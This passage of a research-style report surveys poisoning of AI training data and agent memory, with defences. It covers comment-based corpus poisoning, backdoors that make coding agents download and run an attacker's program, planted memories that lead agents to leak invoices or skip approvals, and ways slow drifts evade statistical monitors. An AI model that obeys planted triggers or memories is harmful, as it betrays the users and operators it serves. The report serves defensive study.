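3. Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the remaining pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters kept about 5.5%.

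The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try commenting on about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the corpus. Allowing for error, Graf and colleagues estimate between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

Most attempts to post a comment would fail because the page doesn't accept them. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so getting 250 into it would take about 6,300 posted comments. Website owners who remove spam therefore also protect future training data.

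The filters in this test behaved much like the random filter in the calculation above. They evaluate whole pages, so one added comment made little difference to whether a page passed. The team also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but this did not significantly improve survival. Poisoning through advertisements would not have worked, because the crawler's copies of more than a million advertising slots contained no advertising text.

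The 0.13% may be too high. Only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account, and the saved pages don't show what spam protection each site has. The filters came from one open project, Dolma 3, and other developers may use stricter ones. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so it is unclear whether 250 comments would have as much effect as 250 documents.

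Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that after rewriting, gibberish poison survived in only 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But claims that one company was better than a rival survived in 65.3%, because the rewriting model treated them as ordinary content. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against the kind of attack for which 250 documents were enough, but a weak one against false claims in normal prose.

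The team then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing such claims, for example that Pfizer was better than Moderna. When the claims made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

The amount of poison seems to have mattered more than its share here too. A model with 709 million parameters gained 11.1 points from about 284,000 poisoned tokens. A model with 65 million parameters gained 9.5 points from about 260,000, even though the poison made up ten times as large a share of its training text. This fits the explanation above if little of the clean text compared the two companies directly.

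To keep planted comments out, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main text. A developer could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

### Backdoors that survive clean training

Post-training, the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, weakened most of the attacks described so far. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training would also remove a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, then turned each into an agent that writes commands for a computer. The attacker controlled only the web text. When a trigger appeared, the poisoned agent was supposed to write a command to download and run the attacker's program.

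All later training used clean data. It included training on example tasks, training on human preferences for safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The trigger was either a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to get into the agent's input, or a file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in that company's normal work.

The table shows the share of test requests for which the fully trained agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. A dash means the team reported no such run.

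| Trigger and model size | 250 documents | 2,500 | 50,000 | About 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 0% | 0% | – | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 0% | 0% | – | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 0% | – | – | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% |

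The last column gives the average of three runs in which 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. At that dose, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the harmful command in 50.9% of single attempts when the file path appeared. It never did so on a standard set of 300 ordinary requests, and it performed about as well as an unpoisoned model.

None of the five runs with 250 documents produced a working backdoor. With 2,500 documents, the most effective backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests, or 0.07% of single attempts. Each document was about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The lower doses had only one run each, and some of those runs used smaller corpora, so the exact figures are unreliable. For instance, the rare string worked better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 documents than with 500,000.

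The results still show that 250 is not a general threshold. Making a model produce gibberish takes far less poison than planting a command that survives thorough retraining. The poison's wording also mattered, since a second style succeeded in at most 3.2% of requests at the highest dose.

Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, even though all three sizes received the same amount of poison in the high-dose runs. But Graf and colleagues found that their company preferences faded more in larger models after fine-tuning. The secret trigger may explain part of the difference, because clean post-training is unlikely to contain examples that correct the response to it. The two teams also tested different behaviours and used different training methods, so we can't tell from these results what would happen in a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

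Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. An operator can restrict which programs the agent may start and require a person to confirm risky commands. This would help against a harmful download even if nobody finds the poisoned documents.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison AI training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It mostly copies state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

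The sites seem to attract few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network might be writing for machines and called the practice "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the project's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

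Some of the material has reached Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl, found content from the network and reported "further signs of LLM ingestion". But a page in Common Crawl must still pass each developer's filters. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual European model, excluded the network's domains from their training data.

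In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that chatbots were still citing such material.

This is weak evidence of poisoned training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. A chatbot that cites a propaganda site probably found it in a search, and the model may be unchanged. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming. They attribute the references to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, also discusses data voids as a target for hostile states.

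A better test would switch off web search and compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the network's pages. No public study appears to have done this for a commercial model. The network has published propaganda on a large scale, and some of it has reached Common Crawl and chatbot answers, but nobody has shown that it changed what a deployed model learned.

The network may be large enough to influence a model trained on its articles. If they averaged 500 tokens, one year's output would make up about 0.016% of an 11-trillion-token corpus, more than the 0.001% that made models repeat medical errors in the study by Alber and colleagues. But removing duplicates should delete many of the copied articles, and a corpus also contains much other reporting on the war in Ukraine. A claim that only the network has covered would be more likely to influence a model.

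Blocking the known domains is sensible and takes little effort, but it misses propaganda on other sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) studied Russian propaganda in search results and found that a blocklist missed most of the documents supporting it, because mainstream sites carried it too. The best language model they tested reached an F1 score of only 0.73 at recognising such documents.

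Smaller languages are probably more exposed because they have less text to outweigh a coordinated campaign. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data. State media isn't necessarily poison, and governments mostly write it for human readers, but a developer who wants a balanced model in Uyghur can't rely on the rest of the web to dilute it.

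### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly because they object to AI companies using creative work without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes plans to flood the web with misleading text. It also describes artists using Nightshade, which subtly alters images so that AI systems learn the wrong things from them. The article reports no measured effect on any commercial model and notes that filtering makes such models hard to poison.

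A loosely organised protest also uses its numbers poorly. If thousands of people each invent a different falsehood, a model may be trained on each one only once or twice. General damage of this kind probably depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, and protesters would have to write an enormous amount to raise that share noticeably. They would be more dangerous if they agreed on one phrase and one response to it, since a few hundred participants could then supply 250 matching documents. But they would have to recruit and coordinate somewhere, and a developer who saw the phrase there could find and delete every document containing it.

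TechRadar suggests that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The fine-tuning results support this concern. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents, a few dozen undetected poisoned ones might be enough for a backdoor to work, although staff could read a collection that small.

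## How long should a write wait?

People can read a few thousand fine-tuning examples before anyone uses them, but not every edit to a large wiki or every change in a busy hospital. A defender can instead hold new writes for a while to give people time to notice the bad ones. How long to hold them depends on how quickly people notice bad writes, how many they never notice, and how much harm comes from delaying the good ones.

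### Reversal times on Wikipedia

The best data on how quickly people notice bad edits comes from Carlini and colleagues, who examined edits to English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022. They searched the editors' comments for phrases that usually mark a reversal and measured the time since the previous edit. Half of the reversals came within five minutes, about 65% within half an hour, 68% within an hour and 90% within a day.

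This curve, like any average of reversal times, leaves out edits that nobody noticed, so "90% within a day" doesn't mean that editors catch 90% of malicious edits. The method also can't separate attacks from honest edits that another editor disliked. It makes editors look faster than they are, because when an editor removes vandalism from several edits back, it measures only the time since the latest edit, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

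### A simple model of a hold

A simple model takes account of the edits that nobody notices:

share caught = (1 − q) × F(T)

T is the length of the hold, q is the share of malicious writes that nobody would ever notice, and F(T) is the share of the rest that somebody notices within T. The table uses the Wikipedia times for F and three invented values of q. The lowest value might suit crude vandalism, and the highest a well-disguised change.

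| Hold | F(T) | Caught if q = 0.05 | Caught if q = 0.2 | Caught if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 48% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 68% | 65% | 54% | 14% |
| 1 day | 90% | 86% | 72% | 18% |
| No limit | 100% | 95% | 80% | 20% |

With q at 0.2, a one-day hold catches 72% of malicious writes, and no hold can catch more than 80%, so waiting longer gains at most eight percentage points. Better reviewers who halved q to 0.1 would gain nine points without a longer hold.

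An organisation can plant errors in a private test copy to estimate q, which can't be read from an edit history. Suppose a manager puts 20 false figures among a month's changes and the reviewers miss 4. The best estimate of q is then 0.2, although with so few errors the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.42. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than a real attacker's.

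The model also assumes that people can see a change while it waits. Wikipedia's reversal times come from live pages, which readers and editors were looking at. When a publisher holds a snapshot, the live page stays public, so the same people can still find the error. But if a hospital keeps changes in a queue that nobody opens, F(T) is zero however long T is.

### Why some hoaxes last for years

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) gives a better idea of how long carefully made falsehoods last. It covers 21,218 hoax articles on English Wikipedia, each about something invented, such as a person or a war. Volunteer patrollers check 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. The study measured the time from that check until an editor flagged the article as a hoax.

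Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the check, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. One hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year.

A hoax that survived its first day had a 90% chance of surviving the next one. Half of these hoaxes lasted at least another month, and 18% lasted another year. If the daily chance of survival had stayed at 90%, only about 4% would have lasted another 30 days. The chance probably rose because editors find the obvious hoaxes first, so those that remain are increasingly hard to spot. A record that has gone unchallenged for a month may therefore still be false.

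One hoax article, about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, passed Wikipedia's review for "good articles" and kept that status for five years. Hoaxes on pages with more daily visitors tended to be caught slightly sooner, but 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each before anyone exposed them.

Kumar and colleagues also showed volunteers a hoax and a genuine article side by side and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The volunteers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program got 86% of the same pairs right, partly because it also used the author's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject. During a hold, reviewers should therefore check this kind of evidence as well as the text. Often they only need to open the account's history.

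Even this long tail leaves out hoaxes that nobody has found. It also covers only wholly invented articles, because Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact in an otherwise correct article. A changed dose is one such fact, and it is probably harder to spot than an invented war.

### What it costs to delay a correction

A hold applies to honest corrections as well. Suppose that a record in a hospital's knowledge base leads to five wrong answers a day for as long as it contains an error. Holding the correction for T days then adds 5T wrong answers. Write m for the number of malicious changes in a year, h for the number of honest corrections, and L for the number of wrong answers that a malicious change would cause without a hold. The hold prevents more wrong answers than it causes if

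m × L × (1 − q) × F(T) > h × 5T.

In the hospital incident described earlier, a false dose led to about 45 wrong answers. If L is 45, the hold lasts one day and q is 0.2, the left side is about 32m and the right side is 5h. The hold is worthwhile only if there is at least one malicious change for every six or seven corrections, and attacks are surely much rarer than that in most hospitals. Even this calculation overstates the hold's benefit, because a malicious change that staff notice within a day would usually cause far fewer than 45 wrong answers.

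The result depends on treating all wrong answers as equally bad, but an attacker would choose a dangerous error, while many corrections fix small ones. If each wrong answer from an attack did ten times as much harm as one left by a delayed correction, one attack for every 65 corrections would be enough for a day's hold to prevent as much harm as it caused. That still isn't a good case for holding everything, but it is a reasonable one for holding the few records where an error could kill someone, provided urgent corrections have a faster route.

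Many changes are not corrections at all. If someone adds a leaflet on a new service or rewords an old one, patients lose little by waiting a day. So it makes sense to ask the author of a change whether it fixes an error that is doing harm now. (An attacker will say yes, so urgent changes still need the phone check described earlier.)

### When reviewers fall behind

So far the length of the hold has been a choice, but with too few reviewers it depends on the length of the queue. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which presents a dataset of Wikipedia hoaxes, notes that manual quality checks there typically have a backlog. If an uncorrected error causes five wrong answers a day, a wait like Russian Wikipedia's 13 days would add 65 wrong answers for each correction.

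Queues also get worse quite suddenly. Suppose a hospital's reviewer can handle μ changes a day, and λ changes arrive a day, at random times. If the time needed for each review also varies at random, a standard formula gives the average wait, including the review itself:

average wait = 1/(μ − λ) days.

If a reviewer can handle 40 changes a day and 30 arrive, the average wait is a tenth of a day. The wait rises to half a day at 38 arrivals and a full day at 39. At 41, the queue keeps growing by about one change a day.

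An attacker could deliberately overload a reviewer who normally gets 30 edits a day by adding ten or so harmless ones daily. Suppose changes go live automatically when the hold ends. If reviewers read only 60% of them in time and would notice 80% of the malicious ones they read, the hold catches 48% of malicious changes, regardless of its intended length. If every change needs approval before going live, honest corrections get stuck too. Limiting how many changes each account can have in the queue helps with both problems, as does reviewing the most dangerous records first.

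### Changes too small to notice

A patient attacker can avoid a hold by making only changes that look harmless. Suppose a medicine's maximum daily dose is 400 mg, and the hospital's software sends any change of more than 10% to a pharmacist. An attacker raises the figure to 440, then over the next few weeks to 484, 530, 580 and 600. No step exceeds 10%, so the software accepts each one, and the recorded maximum ends up 50% too high. A longer hold would only make the attacker wait longer between edits.

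The software should compare each new figure with the last one a pharmacist approved, because the attacker may also have written the previous figure. By the second edit, the figure is already 21% above the approved one and goes to review. The hospital then has to renew its approved figures from time to time, because legitimate changes also add up.

Filters that keep learning from new documents have the same weakness. Suppose a filter accepts a document if its embedding lies within a distance r of the average of the n documents already in the store. An attacker adds documents just inside that limit, all on the same side. Each one pulls the average slightly towards it, so the next can lie a little further out. After i planted documents, the average has moved by about

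r × ln((n + i)/n).

In a store of 1,000 documents, the attacker needs about 1,720 planted documents to move the average by r, and about 6,390 to move it by 2r. If the filter instead uses only the latest 1,000 documents, about 690 are enough to move it by r and fewer than 1,200 to move it by 2r. A filter that forgets old data keeps up better with honest changes, but it is much easier to lead astray. (These figures assume that no honest documents arrive in the meantime to pull the average back.)

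Experiments with simulated robots suggest that monitors can miss slow drift almost completely. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports tests in which the readings available to a robot's control software drifted gradually from normal. As the drift became stronger, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range. This happened with every type of detector, though where the jump occurred depended on the detector's settings and the amount of ordinary noise. The tests did not involve poisoned data, so they are only suggestive, but an attacker who knew a monitor's settings might be able to stay just below such a threshold.

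### How quickly statistics can detect a drift

A monitor can still detect small changes if it adds up weak evidence over many writes. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and the standard method is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"):

1. For each write, compute ln(p₁/p₀), where p₁ is the probability of such a write during an attack and p₀ is its probability in normal use.
2. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
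3. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose half of honest dose changes are increases, but 80% would be increases if someone were slowly pushing doses up. Each increase adds ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, to the total, and each decrease subtracts 0.92. In normal use the total keeps falling back to zero, but during an attack it grows by about 0.19 per write on average. This average is the divergence, D, which measures how much evidence one write provides.

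The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. If γ is the average number of writes between false alarms, the threshold needs to be about ln(γ). The delay before a real alarm is then roughly

ln(γ)/D writes.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to errors in a language model's output, explains that no detector can do better than this when γ is large. With γ at one million, ln(γ) is 13.8, so the dose monitor would need about 72 writes. Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms would only reduce this to about 48 writes.

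D matters much more. With γ at one million, a D of 0.5 gives a delay of about 28 writes, while a D of 0.001 gives about 13,800.

The second figure is probably too high, because the formula wasn't designed for attackers who tailor their changes to the monitor. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an attacker who knows γ and makes the change smaller as γ grows. It proves that for very small changes the delay is closer to ln(γD)/D, which gives about 6,900 writes. If D is as small as 1/γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ. The attack then goes undetected for about as long as the usual gap between false alarms, so the monitor is almost useless.

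The next table applies these results to a measurement that follows a bell curve, with γ set to one million. If an attack shifts the average by s standard deviations, D is s²/2. The last column multiplies the shift by the number of writes to give a rough measure of the total harm before the alarm.

| Shift per write | D | Writes before the alarm | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 28 |
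| 0.045 | 0.001 | 6,900 | 310 |
| 0.0014 | 0.000001 | 460,000 | 650 |

If small harms add up in this way, the slowest attacker does the most damage but takes a very long time to do it. At 2,000 writes a week, the monitor would detect the first attack within hours, the second in about three and a half weeks and the third after more than four years. Ramtin and colleagues show that for harm of this kind, the most damage an attacker can do grows with the square root of γ. An operator who accepts a hundred times as many false alarms can therefore cut that maximum to about a tenth.

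In practice, the attacker's writes are mixed with everyone else's, which weakens the evidence. If only one dose change in 100 comes from the attacker, the share of increases rises from 50% to 50.3%, and monitoring all changes together would take well over 100,000 of them to detect the shift. Monitoring the attacker's account separately would still take only about 72. Keeping a running total for each account and each group of related records therefore helps. An attacker with many accounts would defeat the account totals but not necessarily the totals for related records.

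The theory also requires the operator to know what normal writes look like and what an attack would change. Real editing is uneven, though. Doses may all rise in one week because a manufacturer has revised its guidance, and a monitor that treats each write as independent will raise a false alarm. A person then has to investigate, so these monitors reduce the reading somewhat but still need reviewers. CUSUM also offers little help against a single false dose, because the evidence comes from only one write.

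### Waiting periods for new software packages

Software developers have more experience with deliberate waiting. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that a tool called a package manager downloads from a public registry. If an attacker steals a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious version, projects that update automatically may install it within hours. Several package managers now let users set a waiting period, often called a cooldown, before installing a new version. Willison, a software developer, lists five, including npm and pip, that added or extended this option between October 2025 and February 2026.

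There is good evidence that short waits would have stopped most known attacks that used stolen accounts. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 such incidents from 2018 to 2026, with 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none is known to have lasted more than two and a half days. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The registry removed the remaining release at an unknown time.

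Waiting also did better than checking provenance in this test. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and a one-day wait would have stopped 12 of those anyway. The rule also blocked a real security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Out of 1,000 popular packages, pnpm refused to install the latest versions of 16, and that one release accounted for 14 of them.

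An earlier and smaller review suggests longer waits. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. Woodruff says a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that nobody can know this, because the attacks happened when few people waited.

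That objection matters if the first people to install a release are also the ones who discover that it is malicious. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to take the risk. If everyone waited a week, an attack might come to light a week later. But security companies and automated scanners can examine new releases without using them in a real product, and a wait gives them time to do so. It is unclear how much of the detection comes from them and how much from early users.

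Paterson would rather have the registry itself hold each release for a few days and tell the package's maintainers it is coming. In most attacks of this kind, the maintainers never authorised the release, so they would recognise the problem without reading any code. A hospital could easily copy this by sending every held change to the person responsible for the leaflet. A pharmacist whose account has been stolen will know at once that the change isn't theirs, provided the message goes somewhere the thief can't delete it.

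Like the Wikipedia data, both reviews of past attacks include only attacks that someone discovered. They also contain little about attackers who first earn trust. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, mention the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, in which someone spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before planting a backdoor. Waiting doesn't help if everyone who might check the release already trusts its author.

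People seem to prefer simple settings. Tanaka and colleagues studied a waiting period that GitHub added to Dependabot, its update tool, in July 2025. Within ten months, 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it. Most of those set one general delay, usually seven days, and fewer than a tenth used any of the separate delays for major and minor updates. If a hospital had a dozen different holding periods, its staff would probably ignore most of them.

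A default waiting period also has to be strict to be reliable. By default, pnpm now waits one day but still installs a newer version if no older one fits the request. A knowledge base would have the same gap if it published unreviewed text whenever it had no older version, which is always the case for a newly added leaflet.

### Choosing a wait for each kind of store

Waiting a month before adding text to a training corpus does little harm, unless the text is about recent events. If other falsehoods are caught about as quickly as hoaxes, waiting a month instead of a day would cut the share of known falsehoods that remain from 8% to 4%.

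A developer can impose this wait without the publisher's help by taking two consecutive monthly Wikipedia snapshots and keeping only the passages that appear in both. An attacker would have to keep the edit in place for a month or make it twice, timed so that each snapshot captures it. The developer loses a month of new text and some legitimate rewording.

A live knowledge base can't wait that long, and its records differ too much for one rule. These starting points would suit the hospital:

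| Data | Wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text for a training corpus | One month | Delay is cheap and the model can't easily unlearn an error |
| Examples for fine-tuning a model | Until someone has read a sample and tested the model | Time alone reveals little, because few people see the data |
| A dose or an allergy warning | Until a named approver decides | An unread change must never go live automatically |
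| A new leaflet on an ordinary subject | One day, with a message to its owner | Most obvious errors come to light within a day |
| A visiting hour or a telephone number | None | A wrong answer does little harm and is easy to reverse |
| The withdrawal of a dangerous record | None | Every hour of delay leaves the error in use |

The one-day wait for ordinary leaflets is the least certain of these. It is based on how quickly Wikipedia reverses bad edits, but a hospital has far fewer people looking at each page. If staff never find anything wrong during the hold, the manager should plant a few errors before concluding that there is nothing to find.

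## Can writes by AI agents be held and reviewed?

A one-day wait is tolerable for a nurse's leaflet, but an AI agent may need a note a minute after saving it. A hospital with many agents may produce more notes and edits in a day than its staff could read in a month. Agents also spend much of their time reading emails and web pages written by strangers, and some of that text ends up in their notes.

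### How a stranger's text becomes a memory

In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or a web page, hoping that the agent will mistake it for its user's wish. The effect normally ends with the task, but it can last longer if the agent has memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as a user preference and leak every later invoice too.

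It happens in ordinary steps:

1. The agent reads the email while doing a normal task.
2. When the task ends, the memory software saves a record of it. Some products keep the text whole, and others extract short facts or link the record to older notes.
3. Before a later task, the software searches for relevant notes and adds them to the user's request.
4. The agent follows the false note. It may then save a record of having done so, which looks like a precedent.

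By the third step, the note may say only that the user wants invoices forwarded, with no mention of the email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attack looks like a normal write in one session and a normal read in another. A monitor that checks each session separately never examines the write and the read together.

### What the attacks achieved

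In an early demonstration, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted records in the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, poisoning less than 0.1% of each store. When a request contained the trigger, the agents retrieved a planted record 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a higher average, over 80%. The attacker needed write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into the request.

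*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who only asks questions and reads the answers. The agents store past requests and their own reasoning in a memory that all users share, so a record created for the attacker can influence the answer to someone else. In one test, the attacker tried to make a health-records agent look up the wrong patient. Across all tests, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests led to the intended faulty reasoning.

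Those memories were nearly empty at the start, which probably helped the attacker. When the team raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one set of health records, but stayed above 80% on another set and on a shopping agent.

Companies have already tried something similar as advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in emails over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. Typically, a button for summarising a page also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time, so we don't know how many memories they changed.

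Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how long one bad document can affect an agent. They gave agents a series of tasks, poisoned one result in the first task and did not interfere again. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, simple poison affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. Poison adapted to each memory system did so in 30% to 71%.

The adapted poison often had no effect at first. With one memory system, Graphiti, it worked in the original task in 4% of runs, but in at least one later task in 30%. An operator who watched only the first task would have missed most of these attacks.

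A memory can also become harmful when every experience behind it is real. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) changed which experiences an agent kept, or the order in which it condensed them into a rule, and this was enough to cause bad decisions in tests of six recent models. For example, an agent might learn from ten successful orders of bandages that it can skip the second approval, and then skip it for morphine. No record is false, so a reviewer who read all ten would find nothing to reject. The tests show what happens if someone can influence these choices, but not how often an attacker could do so.

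### Labelling each memory with its source

The simplest defence is to store each note with its source, so that "forward all invoices" is labelled "from an email by an unknown sender". Agents constantly summarise and combine their notes, so the label has to be kept in the new versions.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory and records which earlier memories influenced it. A summary that draws on a stranger's email is trusted as little as the email, and the agent can't use it to justify a sensitive action. This cut the success rate of three attacks to zero and added less than a millisecond per operation.

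The test used a simplified program with fixed behaviour, so a live agent may do worse. A new note also inherits an old note's low trust only if the software detects that the old note influenced it, which it won't do if the link is too weak. The timing figure doesn't account for the useful actions that the labels would block, which may be the main drawback. An agent that works mostly with email and web pages will have mostly untrusted memories.

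Labels wouldn't catch the bandage problem either, since all ten records really did come from the hospital's own orders.

### Quarantine and selective approval

A stricter system quarantines untrusted notes so that no later task can use them until someone confirms them. For a personal assistant, the user is usually the best person to do this, since they know, for example, whether they asked for their invoices to go to a new address. Assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot already let users view and delete saved memories, but users have to check for themselves, and the assistant may have used a false memory many times before they do.

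While a note is quarantined, the agent has to work without it. A milder rule would let the agent use the note as information but not as a reason to send, pay or delete anything. For shared documents, the agent could continue with its own draft while everyone else sees the last approved version.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many attacks quarantine stops on its own, or how many tasks it disrupts. Pan and colleagues tested several defences and found that all gave only partial protection, which varied with how the memory was manipulated.

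Quarantining every write would only move the review backlog, so it makes sense to require approval for just two kinds. One is a write that affects other users. MINJA works because all users share a memory, and giving each user a private memory would confine an attacker's records to the attacker's own account. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone else's account. That is possible, but much harder than asking the agent questions. They didn't test private memories or measure how much worse an agent performs when it can't learn from other users' requests.

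The other kind is a write that can change what the agent does later, such as a payment address or a standing preference. Defending against the invoice attack requires this rule because the attack works even in a private memory. No one appears to have measured the effect of requiring approval for only these two kinds of write, but the number of reviews is easy to estimate, as the example below shows.

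### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a false note can do harm, and needs no reviewer. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest many poisoned notes lose some of their effect anyway. In four of the five memory systems, over series of up to 60 tasks, poison affected a smaller share of tasks after the thirtieth than in the first ten, as newer notes competed with the poisoned ones. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta shows the agent some notes in every session. An expiry date would matter most for permanent notes like these.

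If every copy of a note gets a new expiry date, a false note that the agent keeps using may never expire. A copy should therefore expire when its source does. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where an agent retrieved simple poison, it retrieved a copy, sometimes together with the original.

Dong and colleagues argue, without testing it, that expiry also can't stop an attacker who plants a note just before the victim's request.

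Expiry makes an agent forget some useful things, but careful forgetting may help. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that keeps quality scores with an agent's memories and retires those that are out of date or contradict others. The system beat the best earlier memory system in all 16 comparisons, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. These were ordinary tasks without an attacker, and the system did much more than retire memories, so the result is weak evidence of how well a simple expiry date would work. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes forgetting as a way to repair an agent's memory after poisoning.

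### Comparing a memory with others before use

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, check memories at the moment of use. (Despite the name, this system is unrelated to MemGuard.) It works as follows:

1. Fetch four memories relevant to the request.
2. Have the model reason about the request from each memory separately.
3. Reduce each line of reasoning to a short chain of steps, and measure how far it departs from the others.
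4. Ignore any memory whose chain departs too far, and save that chain as a "lesson".
5. Before acting, compare the agent's plan with the saved lessons, and revise the plan if it resembles one.

This can catch a note that looks harmless by itself. "Always prioritise urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice until a phishing email arrives. The note then leads to a different decision from the one the agent's other memories support.

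The table shows results for a health-records agent under the AgentPoison attack, with two language models and two search methods (DPR and REALM). The accuracy figures are for ordinary requests.

| Set-up | Attack success, no defence | With A-MemGuard | Accuracy, no defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% | 36% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
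| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% | 13% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

The paper claims its defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches the results at the retrieval stage, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but not the final results above. Against MINJA, success fell from about 67% to about 25%. On a question-answering task, the defence helped less against AgentPoison, and in one set-up, success fell only from 48% to 43%.

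Comparing more memories helped. In one set-up, going from four memories to eight cut the attack's success rate from 36% to 4% and slightly improved accuracy. But the model has to reason about each memory separately, so going from four to eight roughly doubles this work for every request.

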